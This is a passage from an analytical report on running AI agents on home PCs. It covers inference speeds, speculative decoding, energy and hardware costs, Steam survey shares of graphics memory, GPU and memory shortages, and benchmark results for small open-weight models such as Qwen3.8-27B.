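MoE models tolerate this much better because they use only a few of their experts for each token. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* reports a test on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti that kept the experts of 24 layers in system memory. The model generated 44 tokens per second and processed a prompt of nearly 100,000 tokens at 1,154 per second. At those speeds, the 40-turn task would take about 13 minutes, slightly less than on the 128 GB Ryzen machine.

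A runner can be faster still if it keeps the model's most frequently used experts on the card. Strata, a project that Hackaday described in October 2026, does this for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an MoE model with 125 billion parameters in its main part. It caches those experts in the card's memory, keeps the full set in system memory, and leaves a lookup table of about 29 GB on the solid-state drive (SSD). Strata's author reports roughly 50 to 90 tokens per second on a 12 GB RTX 5070, depending on the quantisation.

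Hackaday says the model has 24,576 experts and uses only ten for each token. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next GGUF* lists 48 layers with 512 experts each and a selection of ten, so the model probably uses ten experts per layer, or 480 per token. HelixML's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Eight GPUs* (2026) lists 6 billion active parameters. At 4 bits these take up 3 GB, and system memory alone could deliver them only 30 times a second. To reach its claimed speeds, Strata must therefore keep most of the selected experts on the card, quantise more heavily, or use the drafting method described below.

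The speed is plausible, but the quality at the minimum specification is doubtful. Hackaday lists that minimum as 32 GB of system memory, 12 GB of graphics memory and around 80 GB of storage. Fitting 125 billion parameters into 32 GB means storing them at about 2 bits each, and small models compressed that far have failed as agents. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* offers a heavily compressed version that takes 75 GB in total and keeps 80% "top-1" accuracy, which usually means it picks the same next token as the original four times in five. Hackaday got Strata working after some compiler trouble but did not publish its own speed measurement. The model did fairly well on programming questions but mixed up facts about Hackaday's founder and writers.

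Tests of the same model on a Ryzen AI Max+ machine with 128 GB of memory give some idea of how fast a home PC can run when the main part of the model fits in memory. An early set-up reached 15 to 20 tokens per second (Sleeping Robots, *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo*), and a modified version of llama.cpp later reached 38 (Sleeping Robots, *EngramHalo.cpp*).

SSDs are much slower than system memory, so they work well only for storing weights the model seldom uses. Conffab's *Democratizing Frontier LLMs* describes a demonstration in which an RTX 5070 ran a 30B MoE model with 53% of its weights on SSD. Generation sped up from 7 to 21 tokens per second as the most used experts moved into faster memory. With a 744B model, the drive becomes the bottleneck. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* measured drive reads of about 3 GB/s and generation at roughly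 0.5 to 1 token per second. At that speed, the 40-turn task would take at least 9 hours.

### Drafting several tokens for one check

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise stay idle. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This takes little longer than generating one token because the card fetches the weights only once. The runner keeps the proposed tokens before the first one the large model rejects, and the large model supplies the next token. With the standard method, the text is as good as if the large model had written it alone.

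The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the draft model proposes k tokens and each has a probability a of being accepted, a pass yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

tokens. With four proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is about 3.4. The actual gain is smaller because the draft model takes some time too.

On the RTX 3090, drafting raised the 27B model's speed from 37.7 to 129.5 tokens per second on short programming problems, according to ai-suka. Code is fairly predictable, so other text will probably gain less. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* gives its uploader's result for an RTX 5090, where a 1.41 GB draft model raised the speed from 81.6 to 155.8 tokens per second. Both speeds with drafting exceed the maximum for writing one token at a time.

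Drafting may also explain some of the speeds manufacturers advertise. AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and up to 51.8 on the R9700. Their memory bandwidths of about 256 and 640 GB/s allow only 16 and 39 tokens per second with a 16.4 GB file without drafting, so AMD must have used drafting or a much smaller file.

MoE models gain less from drafting because the proposed tokens may each need different experts, which means fetching more weights for each check. Unsloth reports a speedup of 1.3 to 1.7 times for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. HelixML found that drafting helped at low load, which suits a home PC with one agent. A machine serving many requests at once has less idle capacity to use for drafting.

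### Several agents at once

A PC can run several agents at once without slowing each one in proportion to their number, because it can generate a token for every agent each time it reads the model's weights. In the test with two RTX 5090s, *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* reports 141 tokens per second for each of eight simultaneous streams, or 1,128 in total.

Knoop and Holtmann measured how total speed levels off as simultaneous requests increase. They ran Qwen3-8B with prompts of about 2,000 tokens to imitate a small firm's agents. With 16 simultaneous requests, an RTX 5090 generated 889 tokens per second in total and 57 per request. With 64, the total rose to 1,683, but the speed per request fell to 28. An RTX 5060 Ti reached its limit at about 410 tokens per second in total, and with 64 requests users would have waited 37 seconds for the first token.

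Long contexts sharply reduce the number of agents a machine can run at once, because each agent needs its own cache. Wccftech reports that AMD's limits for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are six agents with 95,000 tokens each on the Ryzen machine and two on the R9700. The Ryzen machine is slower but can run more agents because it has four times the memory. The 40-turn task ends with 112,000 tokens in context, more than the R9700 can hold for each of two agents, so that card could run only one such task at a time.

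A datacenter can serve thousands of agents at once. NVIDIA claims over 16,000 tokens per second per GPU for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on its GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. At that rate, a rack would generate about 1.15 million tokens per second, enough for 23,000 agents at 50 tokens per second each. NVIDIA also claims over 200 tokens per second per user, though possibly in a different configuration. SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on B300* (2026) explains that the more users share a GPU, the more slowly each user's tokens arrive. A datacenter operator can spread the price of its hardware over all these users, while a graphics card at home often sits idle.

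### How much energy an agent uses

Knoop and Holtmann's study from January 2026 is the most detailed source on the running costs of recent gaming cards. They tested four models on the RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090 in 79 configurations, using vLLM on rented machines. The 5090 generated 3.5 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as the 5060 Ti. On the 5090, storing Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 instead of BF16 raised its speed by 58% and cut the energy per token by 41%.

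The energy for a million written tokens varied enormously with the length of the prompt and the number of simultaneous requests. These are results for one RTX 5090 with electricity at $0.12 per kWh:

| Model | Prompt length, tokens | Simultaneous requests | Energy per million tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 256 | 128 | 12.6 Wh | $0.0015 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 2,000 | 16 | 83 Wh | $0.01 |
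| Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 8 | 239 Wh | $0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32,768 | 4 | 1,146 Wh | $0.14 |
| Gemma3-27B | 8,192 | 4 | 864 Wh | $0.10 |

The study's most impressive comparisons with hosted prices come from the first row, but no home agent works that way. The last three rows are closer to how one does work, though an agent that keeps its cache would avoid some of the reading. The figures cover only the graphics card, and Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the rest of the machine adds 20% to 40%.

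The log from the two-card server provides a check from real use. The server drew about 500 watts under full load and spent about 3.8 hours of the day generating tokens. At the US household price of $0.1844 per kWh, electricity for those hours cost 35 cents, or 16 cents per million tokens generated. Even a full day at 500 watts would cost $2.21.

On the same assumptions, the 40-turn task takes five minutes, uses 42 Wh and costs 0.8 cents. Keeping the PC on all day so the agent can respond to messages may cost more than running the tasks. A PC that idles at 60 watts uses about $97 of electricity a year, enough for 12,600 such tasks.

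Failed runs multiply the energy needed for each useful result. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 500 real software bugs using an Apple M1 Max laptop, and the model fixed 94. A successful run used 1.5 Wh on average and a failed one 3.0 Wh, so about 90% of the energy went into failures. Including failed runs, each fixed bug took 14.4 Wh, about ten times the energy of a successful run, and 44 minutes of machine time. The electricity per fixed bug still costs less than a cent. Newer models fail less often, which would reduce the waste.

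Pham and colleagues built a small program that predicts failure from signs such as improbable tokens, long outputs and repeated actions. Stopping unpromising runs early saved 15% to 20% of the wasted energy and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. The method did not help with a 1.7B model, whose token probabilities barely predicted success. A step limit could also save some energy, since no coding run succeeded after step 60.

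### When owning the hardware pays

The time it takes for a card to pay for itself is its price divided by the daily saving:

days = card price ÷ (tokens per day × (hosted price − local cost per token))

Knoop and Holtmann calculated how long an RTX 5090 takes to break even with hosted models, using the card's $2,000 list price and hosted prices from January 2026. At 30 million tokens a day, it takes 292 days against GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. At 1 million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. The abstract's claim of "under four months" therefore holds for this card against the more expensive GPT-5 mini, but not against GPT-5 nano. Thirty million tokens a day is also very high for one person. Half of them are output tokens, which an agent generating 214 tokens per second would need 19 hours to produce.

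Agents read far more than they write, so the assumption of equal reading and writing fits them poorly. A host charges for the whole prompt at every call, so the 40-turn task comes to 2,264,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. Many hosts discount text still in their cache. The table shows the price of the task without a discount and with cached text at a tenth of the normal price. It also shows how many tasks would save enough to pay for a $2,000 card, after subtracting 0.8 cents of electricity per task.

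| Hosted model, January 2026 prices | Price of the task | Tasks to pay for the card | Time at 10 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.03–0.13 | 17,000–100,000 | 5–27 years |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.14–0.63 | 3,200–15,000 | 11 months–4 years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.29–12.12 | 165–880 | 17–88 days |

Opus 4.5 was a frontier model at the time, so the last row compares products of different quality. Knoop and Holtmann consider the two GPT-5 models closer to what a gaming card can run. At those models' prices, a new card pays for itself only with heavy use. For example, the two-card server's day of work would have cost about $20 with GPT-5 mini and the cache discount, which would add up to $4,000 worth of cards in about seven months. For light use, a subscription is the more natural comparison, and $2,000 buys over eight years of a $20-a-month plan.

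Falling prices for hosted models make buying an RTX 5090 harder to justify. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the hosted price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and late 2025. If GPT-5 nano's price fell fivefold every year, the total savings from running locally at 30 million tokens a day would never exceed about $1,550, and the card would never pay for itself. Prices for the weakest models fell much more slowly, by a factor of 1.7 per year. Better open-weight models also make the same card more useful over time.

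People who already have a suitable card for games pay only for electricity. The 40-turn task costs them 0.8 cents, so from the first day it is cheaper to run at home than with GPT-5 nano, even with the cache discount.

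## How many home PCs are good enough?

The best public evidence on how many people own a suitable graphics card is a monthly survey of computers that use Steam, Valve's large online store for PC games (Valve, 2026). The results suggest that between 2% and 7% of these computers have the 24 GB of graphics memory that a 27B model needs for a long context. The true share is probably near the bottom of that range.

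### What Steam users own

In November 2026, 35.0% of the surveyed computers had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.8% had 12 GB, 17.1% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. In Valve's September table, 1.4% had 32 GB of graphics memory. The most common amount of system memory in November was 16 GB, at 41.4%, followed by 32 GB at 37.4%.

Valve also lists the most common graphics cards, which gives a second estimate. In September, 0.38% of computers had an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, and another 1.39% had one of three 24 GB cards, the RTX 4090, RX 7900 XTX or RTX 3090. These cards add up to 1.8% of computers, but the share with 24 GB or more is 7.4% in Valve's memory figures for the same month. Rarer cards that Valve groups under "Other" may account for some of the difference. The memory figures also include 0.5% of computers with 64 GB, which no gaming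 card has.

The estimates for 16 GB differ in the same way. The listed cards that come only with 16 GB were in 8.1% of computers in September. Three more cards come in 8 GB and 16 GB versions, and counting them all as 16 GB raises the total to 15.4%. Valve's memory figure was 27.2%.

### Why the shares are unreliable

The survey is voluntary, so its results depend on who takes part. In September, the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language rose by 7.4 percentage points, and the share of computers with 32 GB of system memory rose by 4.8. Both gains disappeared in October, as Windows Central (2026) noted. The RTX 5070's share of all cards rose to 5.9% in September and fell back to 3.6% in October. Wccftech's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* reported a similar rise in the card's share in February, along with a jump in Chinese-language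 users.

The share of Chinese-language users barely moved in November, so that month's changes need a different explanation. The 16 GB share fell by 9.3 points and the 24 GB share by 3.1, while the 8 GB and 12 GB shares each rose by about 8. A change in how Steam measures graphics memory would explain these figures better than the spread of newer mainstream cards, which is ITHome's explanation. The most popular of those cards, the RTX 5070, gained only 0.12 points, and it is very unlikely that so many people replaced their cards with smaller ones in a month.

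Early in the year, Valve admitted that Steam had misreported the memory of some graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). Valve fixed the fault and also changed Steam to report the adapter with the most memory when a PC has several. Many gaming PCs have a second graphics adapter built into the processor, which uses system memory. If Steam counts that memory, it could list a PC with an 8 GB card as having 16 GB of graphics memory.

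This may have inflated the 16 GB share for much of 2026. That share was 6.8% in August 2025 and had nearly quadrupled by July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). HotHardware suspected that Steam was counting integrated graphics or mistaking system memory for graphics memory. TweakTown suggested that the rise came partly from better counting of AMD's Radeon cards, but the Radeon models in Valve's September list that can have 16 GB together accounted for only 3.2% of computers. The 8 GB share in November 2026 was close to the 33.4% that Valve reported a year earlier, so the hardware may have changed much less than the figures did.

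### Three classes of PC

The table groups the shares by what a PC's card can run. The November column includes only the four sizes that ITHome reports, so its figures are minimums.

| What the card can run | Graphics memory | Listed cards, September | Memory figures, September | Memory figures, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models only, if any | 12 GB or less | most of the rest | 62% | at least 56% |
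| A 27–35B model with compromises | 16 to 22 GB | 8–16% | 30% | at least 17% |
| A 27–35B model with long context | 24 GB or more | 2% | 7% | at least 2% |

A fair range is 60% to 90% of computers in the first class, 8% to 30% in the second and 2% to 7% in the third. The November figures are much closer to the card list than the September ones, so the lower halves of the ranges for the second and third classes are more likely. The first class also includes many machines too weak for any useful agent. In September, 19% of computers had less than 8 GB of graphics memory.

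System memory could move some PCs from the first class to the second, because it can hold part of a mixture-of-experts model. A PC with a 12 GB card and 32 GB of system memory has room for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits, but with only 16 GB of system memory, the model would leave little for Windows and other programs. Valve publishes figures for the two kinds of memory separately, so we can't tell from the survey how many PCs have both a 12 GB card and 32 GB of system memory. Disk space is rarely an obstacle, since 85% of surveyed computers had at least 100 GB free in September.

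Steam users also don't represent all computer owners. Only 2.3% of the computers in the November survey were Macs, and people who bought a Mac with a lot of memory for work may never install Steam. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many Macs could run an agent.

NVIDIA claims an installed base of over 150 million GPUs in local machines. Those machines can use the company's AI software, but it is unclear how many can run a capable agent because NVIDIA gives no breakdown by memory or age. The total could include old laptops with 4 GB and office workstations. If 2% to 7% of these GPUs had at least 24 GB, there would be 3 to 10.5 million of them. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA's customers may differ from Steam users. It also excludes AMD and Intel, which together supply 27% of the graphics hardware in the November survey.

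### What a suitable card costs

Graphics cards with more memory have become much more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* compared prices in September 2026 with those at launch:

| Card | Memory | Launch price | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | $299 | 20% |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $448 | 50% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $380 | $500 | 32% |
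| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $761 | 77% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,119 | 49% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,549 | 55% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,999 | 150% |

None of these cards has 24 GB. The only new card in this range with more than 16 GB is the RTX 5090, which costs $3,450 more than the RTX 5080. At launch, the difference was $1,000.

The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025, and the cheapest one still cost $2,250 that autumn. Most of the price increase came in the following twelve months. In Germany, the cheapest model rose by €800 in one month, to €4,850.

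Reports from autumn 2026 differ on how the price then changed. In October, TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* put it at close to $9,000 on the American site Newegg and at £6,000 or more in Britain. Newegg had no stock of its own then, so the $9,000 was the asking price from outside sellers, many of them in Asia, and is a poor guide to the usual price.

The latest figure comes from Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, which cites a Tom's Hardware price tracker and puts the card at $4,920 above its launch price, or about $6,900. That would fit between the September and October reports, but $4,920 is so close to the full price in September that Engadget may have mistaken the price for the increase. A cautious estimate for late autumn is $5,000 to $7,000, with higher prices where only resellers have stock. Even at $5,000, the card takes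 two and a half times as long to pay for itself as at its list price.

The RTX 5090 is also hard to find. TechRadar reported a rumour that NVIDIA had stopped supplying chips for it and was using them in professional cards instead. NVIDIA denied discontinuing the card, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 stock is looking shakier by the day*, but an unnamed card maker said that it couldn't buy the chip and memory it needed, or place a backorder. A company that makes coolers for the card had no orders for the second quarter of 2027. These accounts suggest that few new cards will reach shops soon.

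### Why memory is scarce

Memory makers can earn more from datacenters than from gamers. AI chips in datacenters use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of DRAM. HBM competes for space on silicon wafers with other DRAM, including the memory in PCs, and sells for roughly 30% more, according to Engadget. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and all three have shifted production towards datacenter products. A Samsung executive expected HBM to make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026.

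The shortage affects system memory as well as graphics cards. Tom's Hardware reports that RAM prices rose by 500% in twelve months, so adding system memory is no longer a cheap way to run larger mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA has responded by prioritizing the RTX 5060, according to Wccftech. That card has only 8 GB of video memory, so many new gaming PCs will still be limited to small models.

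Forecasts of when prices will fall range from 2027 to after 2030:

- The financial company BNK expects RAM and SSD prices to fall sharply in mid-2027, according to UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026).
- Jason Chen, the head of the PC maker Acer, thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese memory reaches the market.
- Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.
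- Experts quoted in a South Korean publication predict a flood of new supply in 2029.
- SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects production to lag 20% behind demand until at least 2030.

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because customers are then more likely to sign contracts early, so the makers' sales are better evidence than their forecasts. Engadget reports that Micron has sold 75% of its 2027 HBM output, at prices well above those of 2026, and that Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output. A large fall in card prices in 2027 looks unlikely with so much production already committed. Forecasts for 2029 and later are much less certain, because they depend on new factories and on how fast AI companies keep growing.

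### Other machines to consider

The main alternatives to a new RTX 5090 are used 24 GB graphics cards and computers with unified memory. The table gives each one's maximum text generation speed with a 4-bit 27B model (16.4 GB), without drafting. Actual speeds are lower.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum speed, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 110 |
| RTX 3090, used | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 57 |
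| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 96 GB or more | 819 GB/s | 50 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 17 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 16 |

For running a dense 27B model, the closest substitute for an RTX 5090 is a used 24 GB card, such as an RTX 3090, RTX 4090 or RX 7900 XTX. These cards can hold the model with a long context but have about half the bandwidth. They are already scarce, and between November 2025 and September 2026 the RTX 3090's share on Steam fell from 0.43% to 0.32% and the RX 7900 XTX's from 0.52% to 0.42%. Buying a used card only moves it from one owner to another, so it doesn't increase the number of PCs that can run such a model.

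The DGX Spark has four times the memory of an RTX 5090, and Tom's Guide gave a price of $4,699 for the whole machine, less than the card alone cost in September. The DGX Spark is much slower than the card with a dense model, so its extra memory is more useful for mixture-of-experts models. The same is true of the Ryzen AI Max+, which can also run Windows and games. RTX Spark laptops will probably have similar strengths and weaknesses to the DGX Spark.

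A Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip has a lot of memory and nearly the memory bandwidth of an RTX 3090, but it is a poor choice for anyone who also wants to play Windows games. All the machines with unified memory need a lot of DRAM, so the shortage is likely to raise their prices too.

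## How capable are the models that fit?

The best models that fit on a gaming card do well on short tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing a bug or changing a setting in a desktop application. They are much weaker at recalling facts, solving research problems and working for hours without help. Their performance also depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B completed 79.8% of the tasks in one edition and 5.6% in a later, harder one, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models.

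### The leading models

Four open-weight models released since August 2026 are the main candidates for a 24 or 32 GB card. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B four days later. Hugging Face (2026) describes Muse Glimmer as a 30B model distilled from Meta's larger Muse model, which means it was trained to imitate that model. Meta intended it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that run at home.

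Qwen3.8-27B is clearly stronger than Muse Glimmer. In August, Muse Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several tests. Google's Gemma 4 31B had 30 points at the time, and Qwen3.6 27B had 38. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 soon afterwards.

Inkling 2 Mini followed in November from Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for each token. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) explains its unusual design. The model has 24 layers, and each token passes once through the first six and last six but three times through the middle twelve. Each token therefore goes through the equivalent of 48 layers, while the PC stores only 24. This suits a gaming card, which usually runs out of memory before it runs out of computing power.

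Inkling 2 Mini also scores 20 on the current version of the index, the same as Qwen3.8-27B, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*. It generated 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8-27B to reach that score but needed about a third as much computation. Thinking Machines recommends 32 GB of graphics memory, though the published weights take up about 20 GB.

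The newest candidate is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December. According to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, Alibaba claims that it beats both Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B on most tests and that quantised versions run on a single graphics card. Like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it takes up about 21 GB at 4 bits, leaving about 2 GiB for context on a 24 GB card. Alibaba made its claims on the day of release, so they warrant more caution than results that outsiders have had time to check. Qwen3.8-27B has been available for longer, and Artificial Analysis lists its results on more than 20 tests, so it is the best model for a detailed comparison.

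### What Alibaba reports

The table shows scores from Alibaba's model card, as collected in Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026). Qubrid AI sells access to hosted models, including Qwen3.8-27B.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in existing software | 53.5 | 61.7 |
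| DeepSWE 1.1 | Work on software as a coding agent | 13.3 | 42.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate desktop programs by looking at the screen | 63.9 | 84.3 |
| WebArena-Verified | Complete tasks on websites in a browser | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| AndroidWorld | Use the apps on a phone | 70.3 | 81.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions written by academic experts | 24.0 | 30.8 |
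| Agents' Last Exam | Complete very demanding agent tasks at the first attempt | 10.6 | 20.4 |

The model card also compares Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that is half a year older and was at the frontier in February 2026. Opus scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (78.2) and Humanity's Last Exam (40.0). Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card, scored higher on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop use on which Opus scored 72.7.

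Qwen3.8-27B has almost the same size and architecture as Qwen3.6-27B, so the improvement must come from further training. Qubrid AI attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and to distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the attempts. This may explain why the model gained 29 points on DeepSWE and 20 on OSWorld-Verified but only 7 on Humanity's Last Exam, which mostly tests knowledge.

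There are several reasons to doubt that an owner would get the same results at home:

- Alibaba ran the main coding tests with a context window of 256K tokens, more than even a 32 GB card can hold at the usual cache precision.
- The card gives no scores for a quantised version. A 4-bit copy probably loses a little on short tasks and somewhat more on long ones.
- For most of the coding tests, Alibaba used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. An owner who uses a different harness may get quite different results. The harness also wasn't the same in every comparison between models, as Qubrid AI notes, so the lead that Alibaba shows over Opus on SWE-bench Pro is weak evidence.

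Alibaba also reports results on tests it designed itself, including QwenSWEBench, where the score rose from 49.3 to 79.0 between the two versions. Nobody outside the company can repeat these tests, so they add little to the evidence. But not all of Alibaba's choices favoured its own model. On a visual mathematics test, it used one fixed prompt for Qwen3.8-27B and the better of two prompts for the other models.

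### Do the scores hold up?

Independent tests support Alibaba's figures. Artificial Analysis measured 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and 33.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, all slightly higher than the scores on the model card. The differences could come from the test harness or from chance.

Qwen3.8-27B also did well in an independent test of reading documents, a typical home job. LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting models to documents, tested how well the model extracts structured data from files. It scored 94.7 on short documents and 87.5 on medium ones, according to Qubrid AI. LlamaIndex used an 8-bit version, so this result applies more directly to a 32 GB gaming card than the others do. An agent this accurate would still make enough mistakes reading invoices that the owner should check the amounts before paying.

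But the harness can matter as much as the model. The Decoder reports that Alibaba claimed a score of 51.5 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the test's public leaderboard, the same model scored 24.6% with a small harness called little-coder. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has almost 14 times as many parameters, scored slightly lower with the same harness, at 23.9%. Scores from different harnesses therefore shouldn't be compared.

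### Why one model scored both 52 and 20

In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, and many people concluded that home models had caught up. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score and that two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters scored only one point higher. Qwen3.8-27B also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on a separate index of agent tasks. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, called it the first local model with a frontier-level score.

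By December, the same model scored 20. The model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests in its index. The August score used version 4.1.1, which included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The December score uses version 5.0.2, which replaces those three with harder tests. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared.

Frontier models score about three times as high as Qwen3.8-27B on version 5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It did so at its maximum reasoning setting; one setting lower, it ties with its main rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets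 Dumb*. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller hosted model, scored 36 in October. The best open-weight models available to download then scored 32, but they are far too large for a gaming card.

The old index made the gap look too small partly because many models were close to the top of its tests. When a 27B model gets 90% on GPQA Diamond, a much better model can lead by at most 10 points. Artificial Analysis dropped that test in September for this reason. It also gave more weight to tests with private questions, because developers can train their models on public ones, deliberately or by accident.

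It is hard to say how much of the fall from 52 to 20 comes from harder tasks and how much from training on familiar ones. Both explanations also fit the drop on Terminal-Bench from 79.8% to 5.6%. The best model still scored 67% on the harder edition, so the tasks are possible, and Qwen3.8-27B lacks something that larger models have. The cause matters little to an owner, because the developer never saw a home agent's tasks either.

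### Where the gap is small and where it is wide

The next table compares Qwen3.8-27B with the best model on each test when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index in late October. Artificial Analysis has since made small revisions to some of the tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on four of the nine tests in November, so the gaps are probably somewhat wider now.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8-27B | Best model |
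|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows in online business software | 48.2% | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 16.4% | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change a software project well enough for its maintainer to accept the change | 14.9% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 15.3% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
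| Terminal-Bench 4 | Complete difficult tasks in a terminal | 5.6% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 4.0% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research in a terminal | 0.5% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Office workflows are the closest to what a personal agent does. Qwen3.8-27B completes about half of them, compared with roughly three-quarters for the best hosted model. Qwen3.8-27B also scores 48.0% on a simulated banking test and 44.2% on a business operations test. These results suggest that a home agent can save time on routine work, but only if somebody checks its work.

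The model does worse on coding when the standard is higher. Many older coding tests accept any change that passes a set of automatic checks. FrontierCode measures whether the project's maintainer would merge the change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. A home model's code may run correctly but still need a lot of revision before anyone else would want it.

Qwen3.8-27B's score for using a desktop can't be compared directly with those of the newest frontier models, because developers have moved on to a later edition of OSWorld. Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, but the small gap doesn't show that the models are close. The safest conclusion is that Qwen3.8-27B was competitive at computer use with hosted models from the first half of 2026.

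The gap is almost total on research tasks, where a score of 0.5% on Terminal-Bench-Science means about one success in 200 attempts. This has a large effect on the overall index because coding and science tests make up half of it. If the October weights still apply, Qwen3.8-27B earns only about 3 of the 50 possible points from that half and gets the other 17 of its 20 points from office work and general knowledge.

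Qwen3.8-27B is not strong on general knowledge either. It correctly answered 17.3% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The test lets models decline to answer, and Qwen3.8-27B did so fairly often. It gave a wrong answer to 29% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 24% of all questions. The test's index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which would put the model at about −6 on a scale from −100 to +100. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November, at 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

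A small model can't avoid this weakness entirely, because it has fewer weights in which to store facts. Web search helps a lot, since an agent can look up a date or a product specification. But a model that gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time often doesn't search when it needs to.

### Long tasks

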